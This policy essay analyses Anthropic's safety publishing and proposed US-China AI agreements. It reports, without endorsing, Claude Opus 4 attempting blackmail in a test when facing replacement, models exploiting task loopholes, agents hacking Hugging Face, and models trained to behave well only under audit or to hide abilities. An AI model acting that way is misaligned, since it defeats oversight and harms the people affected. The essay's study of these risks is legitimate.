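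2. They borrowed a technique from signal processing, the sparse autoencoder, to find combinations of neurons that each stood for one concept. They found over 30 million of these in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and suspected that even a small model contains a billion or more.
3. They turned concepts up and down. When they amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in conversations about other things.
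4. They traced how concepts combine. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates "Texas" and then "Austin".

Anthropic has also tried using these methods to find faults in models. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools.

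DeepSeek or Moonshot could repeat all of this interpretability research without Claude, because it requires access to a model's weights and developers have the weights of their own models. Anyone else can do the same work on a Chinese open-weight model.

Anthropic also publishes the results of tests on its models' behaviour. In one test, which Clark described to the House committee, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails suggesting that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it with another model. In some runs it tried to blackmail the executive. Models from every other major developer behaved similarly when tested. A developer in Hangzhou could set up the same test from a description like this.

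Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in October 2025, automates much of that work. One model acts as an auditor, inventing situations and playing the people in them to see whether the model under test will deceive or disobey. Another model reads and scores the conversations.

Anthropic has also published Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to think and behave, and anyone may reuse it. With each major model, the company releases a system card that describes the model's abilities and failures at length. In June 2026 Amodei proposed requiring all frontier developers to publish such cards, along with a summary of their test results and a framework for handling catastrophic risks.

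### What it keeps to itself

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and said he was sure people were trying to steal them. These secrets are about making AI more capable, and Anthropic has never offered to share them.

Safety work can also contain things a developer doesn't want to publish. In September 2026, Amodei listed among efforts to inform the public a risk report from the previous month, which Anthropic had released in redacted form. A risk report describes how a company's models might cause serious harm and how the company is trying to prevent it, so an attacker could use a full version to find weak defences. Mowshowitz values these reports, from Anthropic and others, because they often reveal things that are embarrassing or alarming for the company. But he points out that a company can write one document to satisfy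 the law and another for its own use, as he says Anthropic did under California's AI safety law.

Anthropic shares more with a few trusted outsiders. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government testers received prototypes of safeguards before the company put them into use, along with several versions of its models, including some with no safeguards. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. This is very useful for finding weaknesses, but Anthropic could hardly release an unprotected model publicly.

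Even trusted outsiders get limited access to AI companies. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators the kind of access its employees have. According to Mowshowitz, AI companies have let such evaluators in but have not given them that much access, partly because the companies have intellectual property to hide.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that some companies hide their models' step-by-step reasoning because this makes the models much harder to distil. Hiding the reasoning also prevents outside researchers from checking it for signs of deception.

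### Four cases

Safety research is generally suitable for everyone if it lowers risk wherever a developer uses it and does little to raise capability or show people how to get past safeguards.

| Item | Does it lower risk wherever a developer uses it? | Does it raise capability or expose safeguards? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Petri | Yes, if the developer acts on what it finds | Very little |
| Interpretability methods | Usually | Somewhat, because people can use a model they understand for more kinds of work |
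| Anthropic's private tests for biological weapons | Yes, for an honest developer | Yes, because a developer could train its model to pass them |
| Constitutional AI | That depends on the principles | Yes, because it makes training cheaper |

Petri is the easiest to share. A dishonest developer could use it to train a model that behaves well only during audits, but that developer could also just skip the audits.

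The case for sharing interpretability research is less clear-cut than Amodei's phrase "public good" suggests. He writes that companies avoid using AI for some high-stakes work because they can't set firm limits on its mistakes, and that better interpretability would help. He also warned competitors that Anthropic would try to use its interpretability research to gain a "unique advantage" in business. If understanding a model would make a bank trust it more, the same would be true of an army. The methods are probably still worth publishing, because they do much more to reveal a model's faults than to make it stronger, and a developer that can't see those faults may deploy the model anyway.

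The case for secrecy is clearest for the private tests. Clark argued that tests relevant to national security shouldn't be public, so that developers can't game them. He gave the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose updated version of May 2025 seemed to be approaching the frontier on some public tests, but not on Anthropic's own. When Anthropic asked the updated R1 to speed up the training of another AI model, the median improvement was 8.5%, compared with 200% for Claude Opus 4 and 400% for an experienced human engineer.

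Because the tests are secret, a Chinese developer that wanted to check its model for dangerous knowledge of biology would have to write its own. Anthropic can partly make up for this by publishing results without the questions, as Clark did for R1. DeepSeek then learns that it has a problem but gets little help in measuring whether a fix has worked.

### The hard case of constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is one of the methods Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy, and it makes a model both safer and more useful. In the original 2022 version, Anthropic's researchers had a model answer harmful requests, criticise its own answers using a written principle, and rewrite them. They trained the model on the rewritten answers. Then they had a model choose which of two answers better fitted the principles, and used those choices as feedback for further training.

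The second stage replaces a great deal of human work. For example, a million comparisons would cost a developer $1 million if people charged a dollar for each, but $10,000 if a model could make them for a cent each. These prices are hypothetical, but the method does save money. It also works for qualities other than harmlessness, so a developer can write principles about clear prose or helpful explanations and get a better product. By the definition in the first section, this makes constitutional AI a capability insight as well as safety research.

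The method also works with whatever principles a developer chooses. Anthropic's constitution reflects Anthropic's values, and a Chinese company could replace them with the Communist Party's. Clark told the House committee that the main deliberate restraint Anthropic could find when it studied Chinese models such as DeepSeek's was conformity to party doctrine. In one test, Anthropic had R1 act as an online content moderator with minimal instructions. R1 showed a consistent bias in line with known Chinese restrictions, and both versions were also harsher on posts criticising human rights violations by other governments, including those of Saudi Arabia, India and the United States.

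Of his two main fears, Amodei put authoritarian governments with powerful AI first and misused or badly aligned AI second in his July 2026 statement for Anthropic. Better alignment methods help with the second but could make the first worse, because a government that wants to automate surveillance needs AI that reliably does what it is told.

Publishing was still the better choice. Chinese developers already make their models respect political limits, so constitutional AI would add little to their ability to censor. A powerful Chinese model that nobody controls would also endanger people outside China. The case for publishing weakens if alignment becomes the main obstacle to using AI in weapons or policing. Anthropic's most useful safety research would then also be the most useful to an authoritarian government, and Anthropic might have to publish less of it.

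### What Chinese developers have taken up

DeepSeek had already copied constitutional AI when Amodei said he hoped it would. In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek cited Anthropic's 2022 paper and described using the approach for tasks that have no checkable answer. It used V3's own votes on the quality of answers as feedback to train the model. DeepSeek reported that this considerably improved V3's results in subjective evaluations.

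That is good evidence that published research reaches Chinese laboratories, but it does little to show that the research makes their models safer. Amodei invited DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods, but in the same interview he said its model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests for information about biological weapons, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against providing it. DeepSeek seems to have used the method mainly to get better answers.

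DeepSeek's later models improved only slightly. In 2025 Anthropic put 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponisation to the updated R1, which refused to answer 4. Two Claude 4 models refused 12 and 13. R1 also scored only about 22 out of 100 on tests related to designing and acquiring dangerous pathogens, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. So R1's low refusal rate probably did less harm than the refusal figures suggest, but the same rate in a stronger model would matter much more.

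In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of the previous year, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests in those areas far less often than American frontier models did. Some laboratories may have run safety tests without publishing the results.

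Chinese researchers are working on safety. In issue 422 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark described a roughly 100-page study of about 20 Chinese and Western models by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. He concluded that Chinese researchers worry about much the same things as Western ones and get similar results. In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. This doesn't show that Anthropic's work led to either the study or the commitments, since researchers who study similar models are likely to find similar problems.

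In *China is scared of AI* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings doubts that the worries match so well. He argues that the leaders of Chinese AI companies, unlike their American counterparts, don't warn that AI might end humanity, and that they think self-improving AI is a long way off, partly because they are short of computing power. China's government tests most new public models before release, but mainly for political and social risks, such as what a chatbot says about Taiwan or whether children become dependent on it. Clark and Chan may both be right, because Clark was writing about researchers at a state-backed laboratory and Chan about companies and policymakers. A safety team in Shanghai can share Anthropic's concerns without giving a company like Moonshot a reason to delay a release.

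Distrust of Anthropic is another obstacle. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote a widely circulated blog post in September 2026, partly translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu wants everyone to have cheap access to the best AI and writes that he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Engineers who think Anthropic wants to keep the best AI for itself are less likely to believe its account of which risks should delay a release, and the closure of Claude has probably added to their distrust. They may still use its methods, as physicists and chemists have often done with work from rival countries.

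The closure has a smaller practical effect on safety tools. Petri works with models from different companies, so a Chinese laboratory can use its own model as the auditor and another as the judge. It may get worse results, because a weaker auditor designs less thorough tests, and a model may share the blind spots of a closely related model it is checking. A safety team at a Chinese-controlled firm also can't openly run experiments on Claude, for example to compare its own model's behaviour with Claude's. These losses are real, but having few reasons to run the tests at all is a much bigger problem.

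Chinese laboratories' safety practices matter to many developers elsewhere. Roughly 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face start from a Chinese base model, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Much of Anthropic's published work on refusals is of limited use for these models, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the refusals with further training.

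Research on "modular" training may suit them better. Amodei mentioned it in July 2026 as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, citing joint work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. If a developer could keep dangerous knowledge in a separate part of a model and delete that part before release, a user who removed the model's refusals would get much less dangerous information from it. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so Moonshot and Alibaba might have more use for such a method than Anthropic does.

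## The agreements proposed with Beijing, and the response

Anthropic can publish a safety method on its own, but an agreement on AI safety needs Beijing's consent. In February 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that he was "relatively skeptical" about the chances of cooperating with China, "but I think we should try". By September 2026, he had set out four possible agreements, ranging from a ban on AI help with biological weapons to a worldwide pause.

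### What Amodei expected from talks

American officials had already tried to discuss AI safety with China. Amodei wasn't involved, but he understood that the Chinese side wasn't very interested. The two governments held talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to hand the decision to a machine, and neither can check whether the other is keeping it.

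Jordan Schneider, who was interviewing Amodei, suggested Xi's decision to take climate change seriously as a hopeful precedent. Amodei replied that China had a mixed record on its climate commitments, and that AI companies also varied in how well they followed their voluntary safety policies. He could imagine treaties or statements of intent making things perhaps "10% safer", and he wanted governments to take that 10%.

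He thought only very strong evidence of danger could achieve more. The arguments he had seen were good enough to worry him but "not anywhere near strong enough" to make two rival superpowers give up the technology or pause. He told people who wanted a pause that their first task was to find that evidence, and he expected everyone to learn a lot over the next year to year and a half.

The attack on Hugging Face came 17 months later and helped persuade Amodei to call for pacing. It fell short of the standard he had set in 2025, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. His alarm rests on a forecast that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A Chinese official who doesn't accept the forecast could reasonably treat the attack as one American company's failure.

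Amodei had been no more hopeful in January 2026. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) quotes him calling AI such a "glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain it at all. His only exception then was for biological weapons.

### Four levels of agreement

*We Must Pace the Frontier* first proposes outside evaluators inside each AI company, then common limits for companies in democracies, and third, coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei divided this coordination into four levels, which HK01's *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車* lists from least to most ambitious.

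| Level | What both governments would agree | What each would need to check | How Amodei rates the chances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No AI help with biological weapons | That the other side's models refuse to help, and that no secret programme uses AI | Good enough to hope for at the September summit |
| 2 | Common tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release | That companies test the models they actually release and hold back any that fail | A place to start, like the first level |
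| 3 | A speed limit on AI that improves itself | How fast the other side's AI is improving, and how much of the work AI is doing | "Very difficult" |
| 4 | A worldwide slowdown or pause | That nobody is secretly training a stronger model | Unlikely |

According to The Indian Express, Amodei thought there would be more room to negotiate limits if the United States first widened its lead over the next three to five years. He also fears a takeover of the internet within 12 months, well before that period would end.

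He also warned democracies not to be naive. If they held back their own AI because they believed China was doing the same, and China broke the agreement, China's AI might become powerful enough to give it geopolitical dominance, he said, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *狠踩大陸AI發展？科技巨頭拋「AI減速論」 環球時報指是冷戰劇本*. How far democracies could safely go therefore depends largely on whether they could catch China cheating and how much China would gain by it.

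### Biological weapons

Before the September summit, Amodei said he hoped Trump and Xi would agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. The remark appears in a news report quoted in *Silly* (2026), a blog post that ridicules it.

If such a ban applied to the governments themselves, it would add little to the Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries have joined. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

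A ban could also require AI companies to stop their models from helping anyone build such a weapon. This version is more promising, because a terrorist's virus could kill people in both countries no matter which company's model helped design it. It is also easier to check, because American testers can ask a public Chinese model biological questions and count the refusals, as Anthropic did with DeepSeek's R1. Chinese testers would need similar access to Claude, so Anthropic would probably have to make an exception to its restrictions.

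*Silly* objects that China could break a ban undetected, since AI developers can work on closed networks. That is true of a secret military model, because outsiders have no access to it. But a lone terrorist would use a publicly available model, which outsiders can test.

Compliance would cost companies money. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are additional models that detect and block answers about biological weapons. For some Claude models, these classifiers account for almost 5% of the cost of serving users. Classifiers can't protect open-weight models, so to comply fully, developers of those models would have to remove the dangerous knowledge before release or keep their most capable models closed. Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so even the least ambitious agreement could require more of China than of the United States.

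### Tests before release

At the second level, powerful models would go through common tests before release. The tests would cover hacking, help with biological weapons, and alignment, meaning whether the model does what its makers intend.

China may be better prepared for such an agreement than the United States. Its government already tests new public models for political risks, so it would need different tests more than new powers. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order favoured voluntary partnerships with AI companies over mandatory approval before release. A president who signed the agreement would probably need a new law from Congress to enforce it on a company that refused.

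The two governments would also have to decide who sees the tests and the models. Anthropic keeps its best biological tests private, and a good hacking test contains ideas for attacks. Each government could keep its questions private by testing the other country's models itself and sharing only the results. But it would then have access to a rival's unreleased model for days or weeks, long enough to look for weaknesses or distil it.

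Even perfect pre-release testing would have missed the attack that alarmed Amodei. SBS's *눈떴더니 내 AI가 사람들을…" AI 리더들이 공포에 떠는 이유*, which describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices, reports that some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills at the time. To prevent a similar attack, an agreement would have to cover how companies use models internally, and neither government is likely to welcome the other's inspectors inside its companies.

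### The speed limit

Amodei's speed limit would apply to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building its successor. For example, a hypothetical company needs 12 months to build its first generation of AI, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The second generation takes 8 months, the third 5.3 and the fourth 3.6. After 35 months, the company has finished eight generations. If an agreement required at least 6 months for each generation, the company would have finished four in that time.

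The limit makes no difference for the first 20 months and then matters more with each generation. Real progress would be less regular, because human and AI researchers would still have to wait for chips and experimental results.

Amodei compared the speed limit to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear missiles. Each side could still deter the other, but with less risk of an uncontrolled build-up.

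Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express, thinks the comparison fails on verification. Satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same as one answering questions about recipes. Sinha prefers a comparison with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed underground tests, which were much harder to detect. On that precedent, Washington and Beijing should first limit what they can observe, such as large chip purchases or the power use of data centres.

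SALT also shows the danger of limiting the wrong thing. The 1972 agreement capped missile launchers but not warheads, and both countries then put more warheads on each missile. A cap on chips would have a similar weakness, because a country that found a large compute multiplier could do more research with the same number of chips without breaking the agreement. Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable".

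The alternative is to limit results, for example by capping how much models can improve each year on an agreed set of tests. That works only for models the other side can test, and a developer could train a model to hide some of its abilities.

Amodei expects a speed limit agreed with China to be "very difficult" because of the military reasons for moving fast. But in November he made speed limits one of his five principles for American law. A domestic limit could help negotiations with China, since American inspectors would learn from American companies whether AI self-improvement can be measured reliably. Without a reliable measure, the two countries would have little way to verify that the other was complying with a treaty.

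Others had already asked Washington to begin this work. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In August, the Institute for Progress recommended using the government's existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also wanted countries with national AI institutes to develop verification technology together.

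### A slowdown or pause

The top level is a worldwide slowdown, or even a pause. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* noted that Amodei considers such an agreement "unlikely". His main reason is that it would be difficult to verify.

Anthropic had raised the idea three months before his essay, in *When AI Builds Itself*, a report of 4 June 2026. The report proposed that well-resourced laboratories in several countries slow down or pause together, provided each could confirm that the others had done so. The company conceded that this would be harder to verify than nuclear arms control, but cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the proposal in detail and expresses doubt that it could work.

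Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors did the same at an American plant. They could check what came out without learning how to build it. This is harder with AI. An inspector might learn something from a data centre's power supply, but to be sure what a company is training, the inspector would probably have to look at its code, which contains the company's most valuable secrets.

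Supporters of a much stricter treaty accept this drawback. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes the full text of an example treaty, concedes that verification could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would give up the American lead and hurt industry and financial markets. It argues that racing to build superintelligence would be even more dangerous. Amodei gives the American lead much more weight, so he could agree that the treaty has all these drawbacks and still reject it.

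A pause would be easier to verify than a speed limit in one respect, because inspectors would only need to find out whether anyone was training a new frontier model, not how fast it was improving. However, there would be more to gain by cheating. A country that ignored the agreement for a year would gain six months on the other if the agreement halved the rate of progress, and a full year if it was a complete pause.

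Fudan's analysts give other reasons for doubt. New models appear every few weeks or months, so the technology could advance several generations while diplomats were still negotiating. They also point out that eight technology companies agreed in May 2026 to run their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, which makes American development harder for outsiders to inspect. China would therefore have trouble verifying American compliance too, a problem that gets little attention in the American debate.

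Their argument about the number of developers is weaker. They think a pause can't work because thousands of startups, universities and open-source groups are also developing AI. But very few of these can afford the chips to train a frontier model. An agreement among the few companies that can afford them would stop most progress at the frontier, even if everyone else kept catching up with existing models.

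### Beijing's response

China's foreign ministry responded on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay appeared. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, The Korea Times reported in *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*.

When a Reuters reporter asked about calls for a slowdown and the claim that a Chinese advantage in AI could endanger American security, Guo replied for China that people were spreading "threat narratives". He objected to the way Americans describe China. In the remarks that news outlets carried, he did not reject common tests, a ban on AI help with biological weapons, or even a slowdown.

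Global Times, the state newspaper, had gone much further the day before. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and accused Amodei of planning to strangle China's industry first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本* reports that Global Times accepts that AI brings real dangers, including loss of control, and that all countries share them. But the newspaper argues that China is too large a supplier of AI for anyone to leave out, and that dividing the world's AI industry would make accidents more likely, which would defeat the purpose of pacing.

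Much of this is compatible with Amodei's view. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", so the charge that he wants to exclude China from governing AI is wrong as stated. But he wants democracies to agree on limits among themselves before they negotiate with Beijing, and to keep their lead while they negotiate. A Chinese official could fairly complain that China would join only after other countries had written the rules. Xi has proposed a different framework for governing AI, built among the countries of the Global South, in which China would help write the rules.

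In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto attributed the words "Cold War playbook" to Xi, but they came from a newspaper editorial. The difference matters to anyone judging whether Beijing might negotiate, because a government that wants an agreement can ignore an editorial more easily than it can back away from a remark by its leader.

Hu Xijin, a commentator and former editor of Global Times, wrote one of the hostile replies, *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (Hu, 2026). He believes Amodei wants to reduce the dangers of AI, but thinks Amodei also means the slowdown to be a cage for Chinese AI, because American companies can't match China's cheap and widely used models in an open market. Hu argues that AI is still embedded in geopolitics, rather than the reverse, so China has to ask how Washington would use a slowdown.

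Hu, who says he isn't an AI expert, writes that almost everyone he knows who has installed the AI agent OpenClaw, or plans to, keeps it on a separate computer for fear that it will read their private files or steal their bank passwords. So Chinese people don't need an American essay to make them worry about agents, though they may still want their own companies to win.

Fudan's analysts, writing in June, were more interested in Anthropic's motives. They noted that the company filed confidentially for its share offering three days before it raised the idea of a pause, and released two new models five days after. They also found its willingness to slow down vague. Anthropic has since made a firmer commitment by admitting embedded evaluators, though this doesn't in itself slow development.

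Lizzi C. Lee, who studies China at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that each government wants to make sure the other can't cut off its access to technology. If Washington wants help with frontier safety while restricting China's access to frontier compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" A ban on AI help with biological weapons is one possible answer, because China could comply without any American chips. It is much less clear what China would get in return for accepting a speed limit on AI development.

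On 13 September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that "hostile forces" could use AI against the country's political and ideological security. He cited the power of Anthropic's and OpenAI's technology, and warned that some countries and organisations could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that he also wanted China to build a system for managing AI risks more quickly.

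Chen's fear of hacking gives Beijing a reason to want American models tested before release. But his fear for ideological security is no basis for an agreement, because Americans may legally publish many of the ideas the Chinese Communist Party considers dangerous.

### Trump's response

President Trump rejected a slowdown almost as quickly as Beijing had rejected the essay. On 13 September he said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He also called the fear of AI a "hoax", according to Sinha, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

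David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that the leading companies need no permission to slow down. That is true of a single company, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry that a company that slows down alone will fall behind. Companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, and none of them can negotiate a treaty with China.

Trump's view of the competition could make an agreement harder to reach. Sinha describes a preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which called for a pause in 2023. The preprint models a race between two players, whose outcome depends on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how much harm a loss of control would do, and how sure the players are that the prize exists. In some cases both players prefer to pause. In others both race, or both would like to pause but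 each fears the other will cheat. In a fourth case, which Sinha thinks resembles Amodei's view of China, the leader pauses and the player behind sprints to overtake it.

A simpler calculation shows why the value of winning the race matters. Suppose a government thinks that breaking a pause would give it a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, and that it counts losing control as a loss of 200 points.

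- If winning is worth 50 points, breaking the pause brings an expected gain of 15 and an expected loss of 20, so the government keeps the agreement.
- If winning is worth 100 points, the expected gain rises to 30 and the government breaks it.
- If new evidence then raises the chance of losing control to 20%, the expected loss becomes 40 and the government keeps the agreement after all.

Trump, who says that nothing matters except winning, is in the second position. Amodei had the third in mind in 2025, when he said that only compelling evidence of danger might change the two governments' behaviour. The July attack apparently moved Amodei in that direction, but it had no similar visible effect on Trump.

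Still, only the third and fourth levels require the slowdown that Trump rejected. An American company could test its models before releasing them and refuse to help with biological weapons, and still develop new models about as fast as before. The two narrow agreements therefore remained possible after his remarks.

### The hotline and the dialogue

On 25 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. In its statement, Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", Reuters reported. The next exchange was due by November.

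The incident channel doesn't fit any of Amodei's four levels because it doesn't limit anyone's AI. It is closer to another of his September suggestions, sharing incident data with Beijing. Sinha says Amodei gave that suggestion a single sentence.

It could still be valuable. Suppose a group of agents like the one in July broke into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and might take it for an operation by the American government. American officials could tell them that a company had lost control of its agents, and explain how to shut them out.

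Beijing might not answer a hotline call, or believe what it was told. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Washington and Moscow, however, agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, about six weeks before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain. This shows that rivals can start with communication and go on to agree on limits when both want them, though the hotline didn't bring about the treaty, which followed years of negotiation.

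In the November footnote, Amodei praised both the hotline and White House steps "to encourage further cooperation". He mentioned no incident that either side had reported and no agreement that the dialogue had produced. He had good reason to publicise any success, so his silence suggests that the first two months had brought little progress. Meanwhile, Washington had restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and Beijing had promised countermeasures.

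## Whether chip controls and safety agreements help or hinder each other

Amodei asks the United States to slow its own AI development and to widen its lead over China. Aditya Sinha, in The New Indian Express, called this a tension that the September essay leaves unresolved. The United States can do both if China develops AI more slowly than it does. For example, if American developers made as much progress in a year as developers now make in 8 months, and chip controls limited Chinese developers to 6 months' worth, the American lead would grow by 2 months' worth of progress a year.

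The combination works if the controls slow China more than pacing slows the United States. If they don't, Amodei needs China to agree to slow down, and it matters whether the controls make that agreement easier or harder to reach.

### The case for combining them

The main argument is that a lead gives democracies time. In September Amodei wrote that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when studying AI models to learn about alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment.

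According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. That explains why, as NDTV reported, he wanted a lead "as large as possible". Anthropic credits the democracies' present lead in compute partly to export controls, so on this view the controls have already given democracies some of the time that Amodei wants to use for slowing down.

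Chip scarcity, which Chinese executives complain about, might also give Beijing a reason to bargain. But a shortage gives Washington leverage only if Washington might relieve it, and Amodei wants to keep export controls in place while the talks go on. Beijing, for example, got lower American tariffs in 2025 because it was willing to lift a restriction on rare earths and guarantee supplies.

Washington could instead promise not to tighten the controls further. That is a smaller offer, and Beijing may not want American chips as badly as the argument assumes, since it kept most of the H200s out. Washington's leverage will also shrink as China learns to make better chips. Amodei suggests that the United States widen its lead for three to five years so that it has more room to negotiate, but China could need American chips less by then.

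The most practical argument for compatibility is that inspectors can count chips. A frontier training run needs many of them, only a few companies can make the best ones, and shipping, installing and powering them leaves a trail that software does not. A government that licenses chip exports already has records of who bought what. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security bill would also require exported AI chips to carry a means of checking their location. Mowshowitz lists it as one of three bills that Amodei requested from Congress.

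However, strict controls also push Chinese buyers towards chips that Washington can't count. Suppose China buys 900,000 chips from licensed sellers and 100,000 from smugglers. A tenth of these chips are missing from American export records. If Washington then stops the licensed sales and smuggling doubles, China gets only 200,000 new chips, but none of them are in the records. Chips that Huawei makes in China aren't in the records either. An agreement would also need to let China count American chips, which export controls don't help with.

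### What leads of 4, 12 and 24 months would buy

Whether the lead gives democracies enough time is partly a matter of arithmetic. Four months is at the low end of current estimates and comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones. Anthropic thinks tighter controls could extend the lead over China to between 12 and 24 months. The calculation below makes four assumptions:

- Chinese developers keep improving at today's speed, whatever American developers do.
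- A country that is four months behind needs four months to reach today's frontier.
- AI becomes critically dangerous, or critically useful, at the same level of capability in both countries.
- American developers work at half speed, so gaining one extra year takes 24 months and gaining two takes 48.

The lead that remains is then the starting lead minus the extra time.

| American lead at the start | After one extra year | After two extra years | How much controls must slow China for a tie |
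| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | China ahead by 8 months | China ahead by 20 months | 33% for one year, 42% for two |
| 12 months | Level | China ahead by 12 months | Not at all for one year, 25% for two |
| 24 months | United States ahead by 12 months | Level | Not at all |

In the first row, American developers make 12 months of progress in 24 months, while Chinese developers make 24. The Chinese developers start 4 months behind and finish 8 months ahead. For the two to finish level, the controls would have to limit Chinese developers to 16 months of progress, a third less than usual. If American developers instead stopped for a year, the controls would have to slow Chinese developers by two-thirds. A long, gentle slowdown would therefore work with weaker controls than a short pause would.

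With a four-month lead, slowing down alone for a year would put China ahead unless the controls start to work much better. Most estimates put the US lead over Chinese models somewhat higher, at six or seven months. Amodei wrote in November that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the lead is six and a half months, a one-year slowdown would leave China five and a half months ahead. Only the longest lead in Anthropic's forecast would cover a two-year slowdown, which would use up all of it.

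The first assumption is probably wrong, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save energy. Drafting includes distillation and the adoption of efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without it.

Suppose drafting always lets Chinese developers close half of the gap they would otherwise have. If American developers take an extra year, the underlying gap falls from 13 months to 1, and drafting halves that, leaving the United States half a month ahead rather than five and a half months behind. It could slow down by 13 months before losing its lead. This supports ChinaTalk's conclusion that pacing would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. 80,000 Hours makes a similar argument against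 people who say the United States can't slow down because China would catch up.

But Amodei also wants to stop distillation, and he can't count these months twice. If American companies prevented every kind of drafting, their lead would grow to 13 months, but each month of slowdown would then shorten it by a full month. They could still slow down by only 13 months in total. The 13-month estimate is also uncertain.

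ChinaTalk adds that American companies could give up a large share of their compute and be set back less than people expect, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. If better chips and algorithms make a developer's effective compute grow 16-fold a year, halving it sets the developer back by only three months, but it also gives safety researchers only three extra months.

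Companies could keep building models at the usual speed but wait longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve or even widen the American lead, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to copy. The delay would help limit misuse by customers, but it would not prevent accidents inside a company, such as the July attack.

Amodei's own legislative proposals would use far less than a year. The most specific is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve future ones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and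 he assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every improvement to a model.

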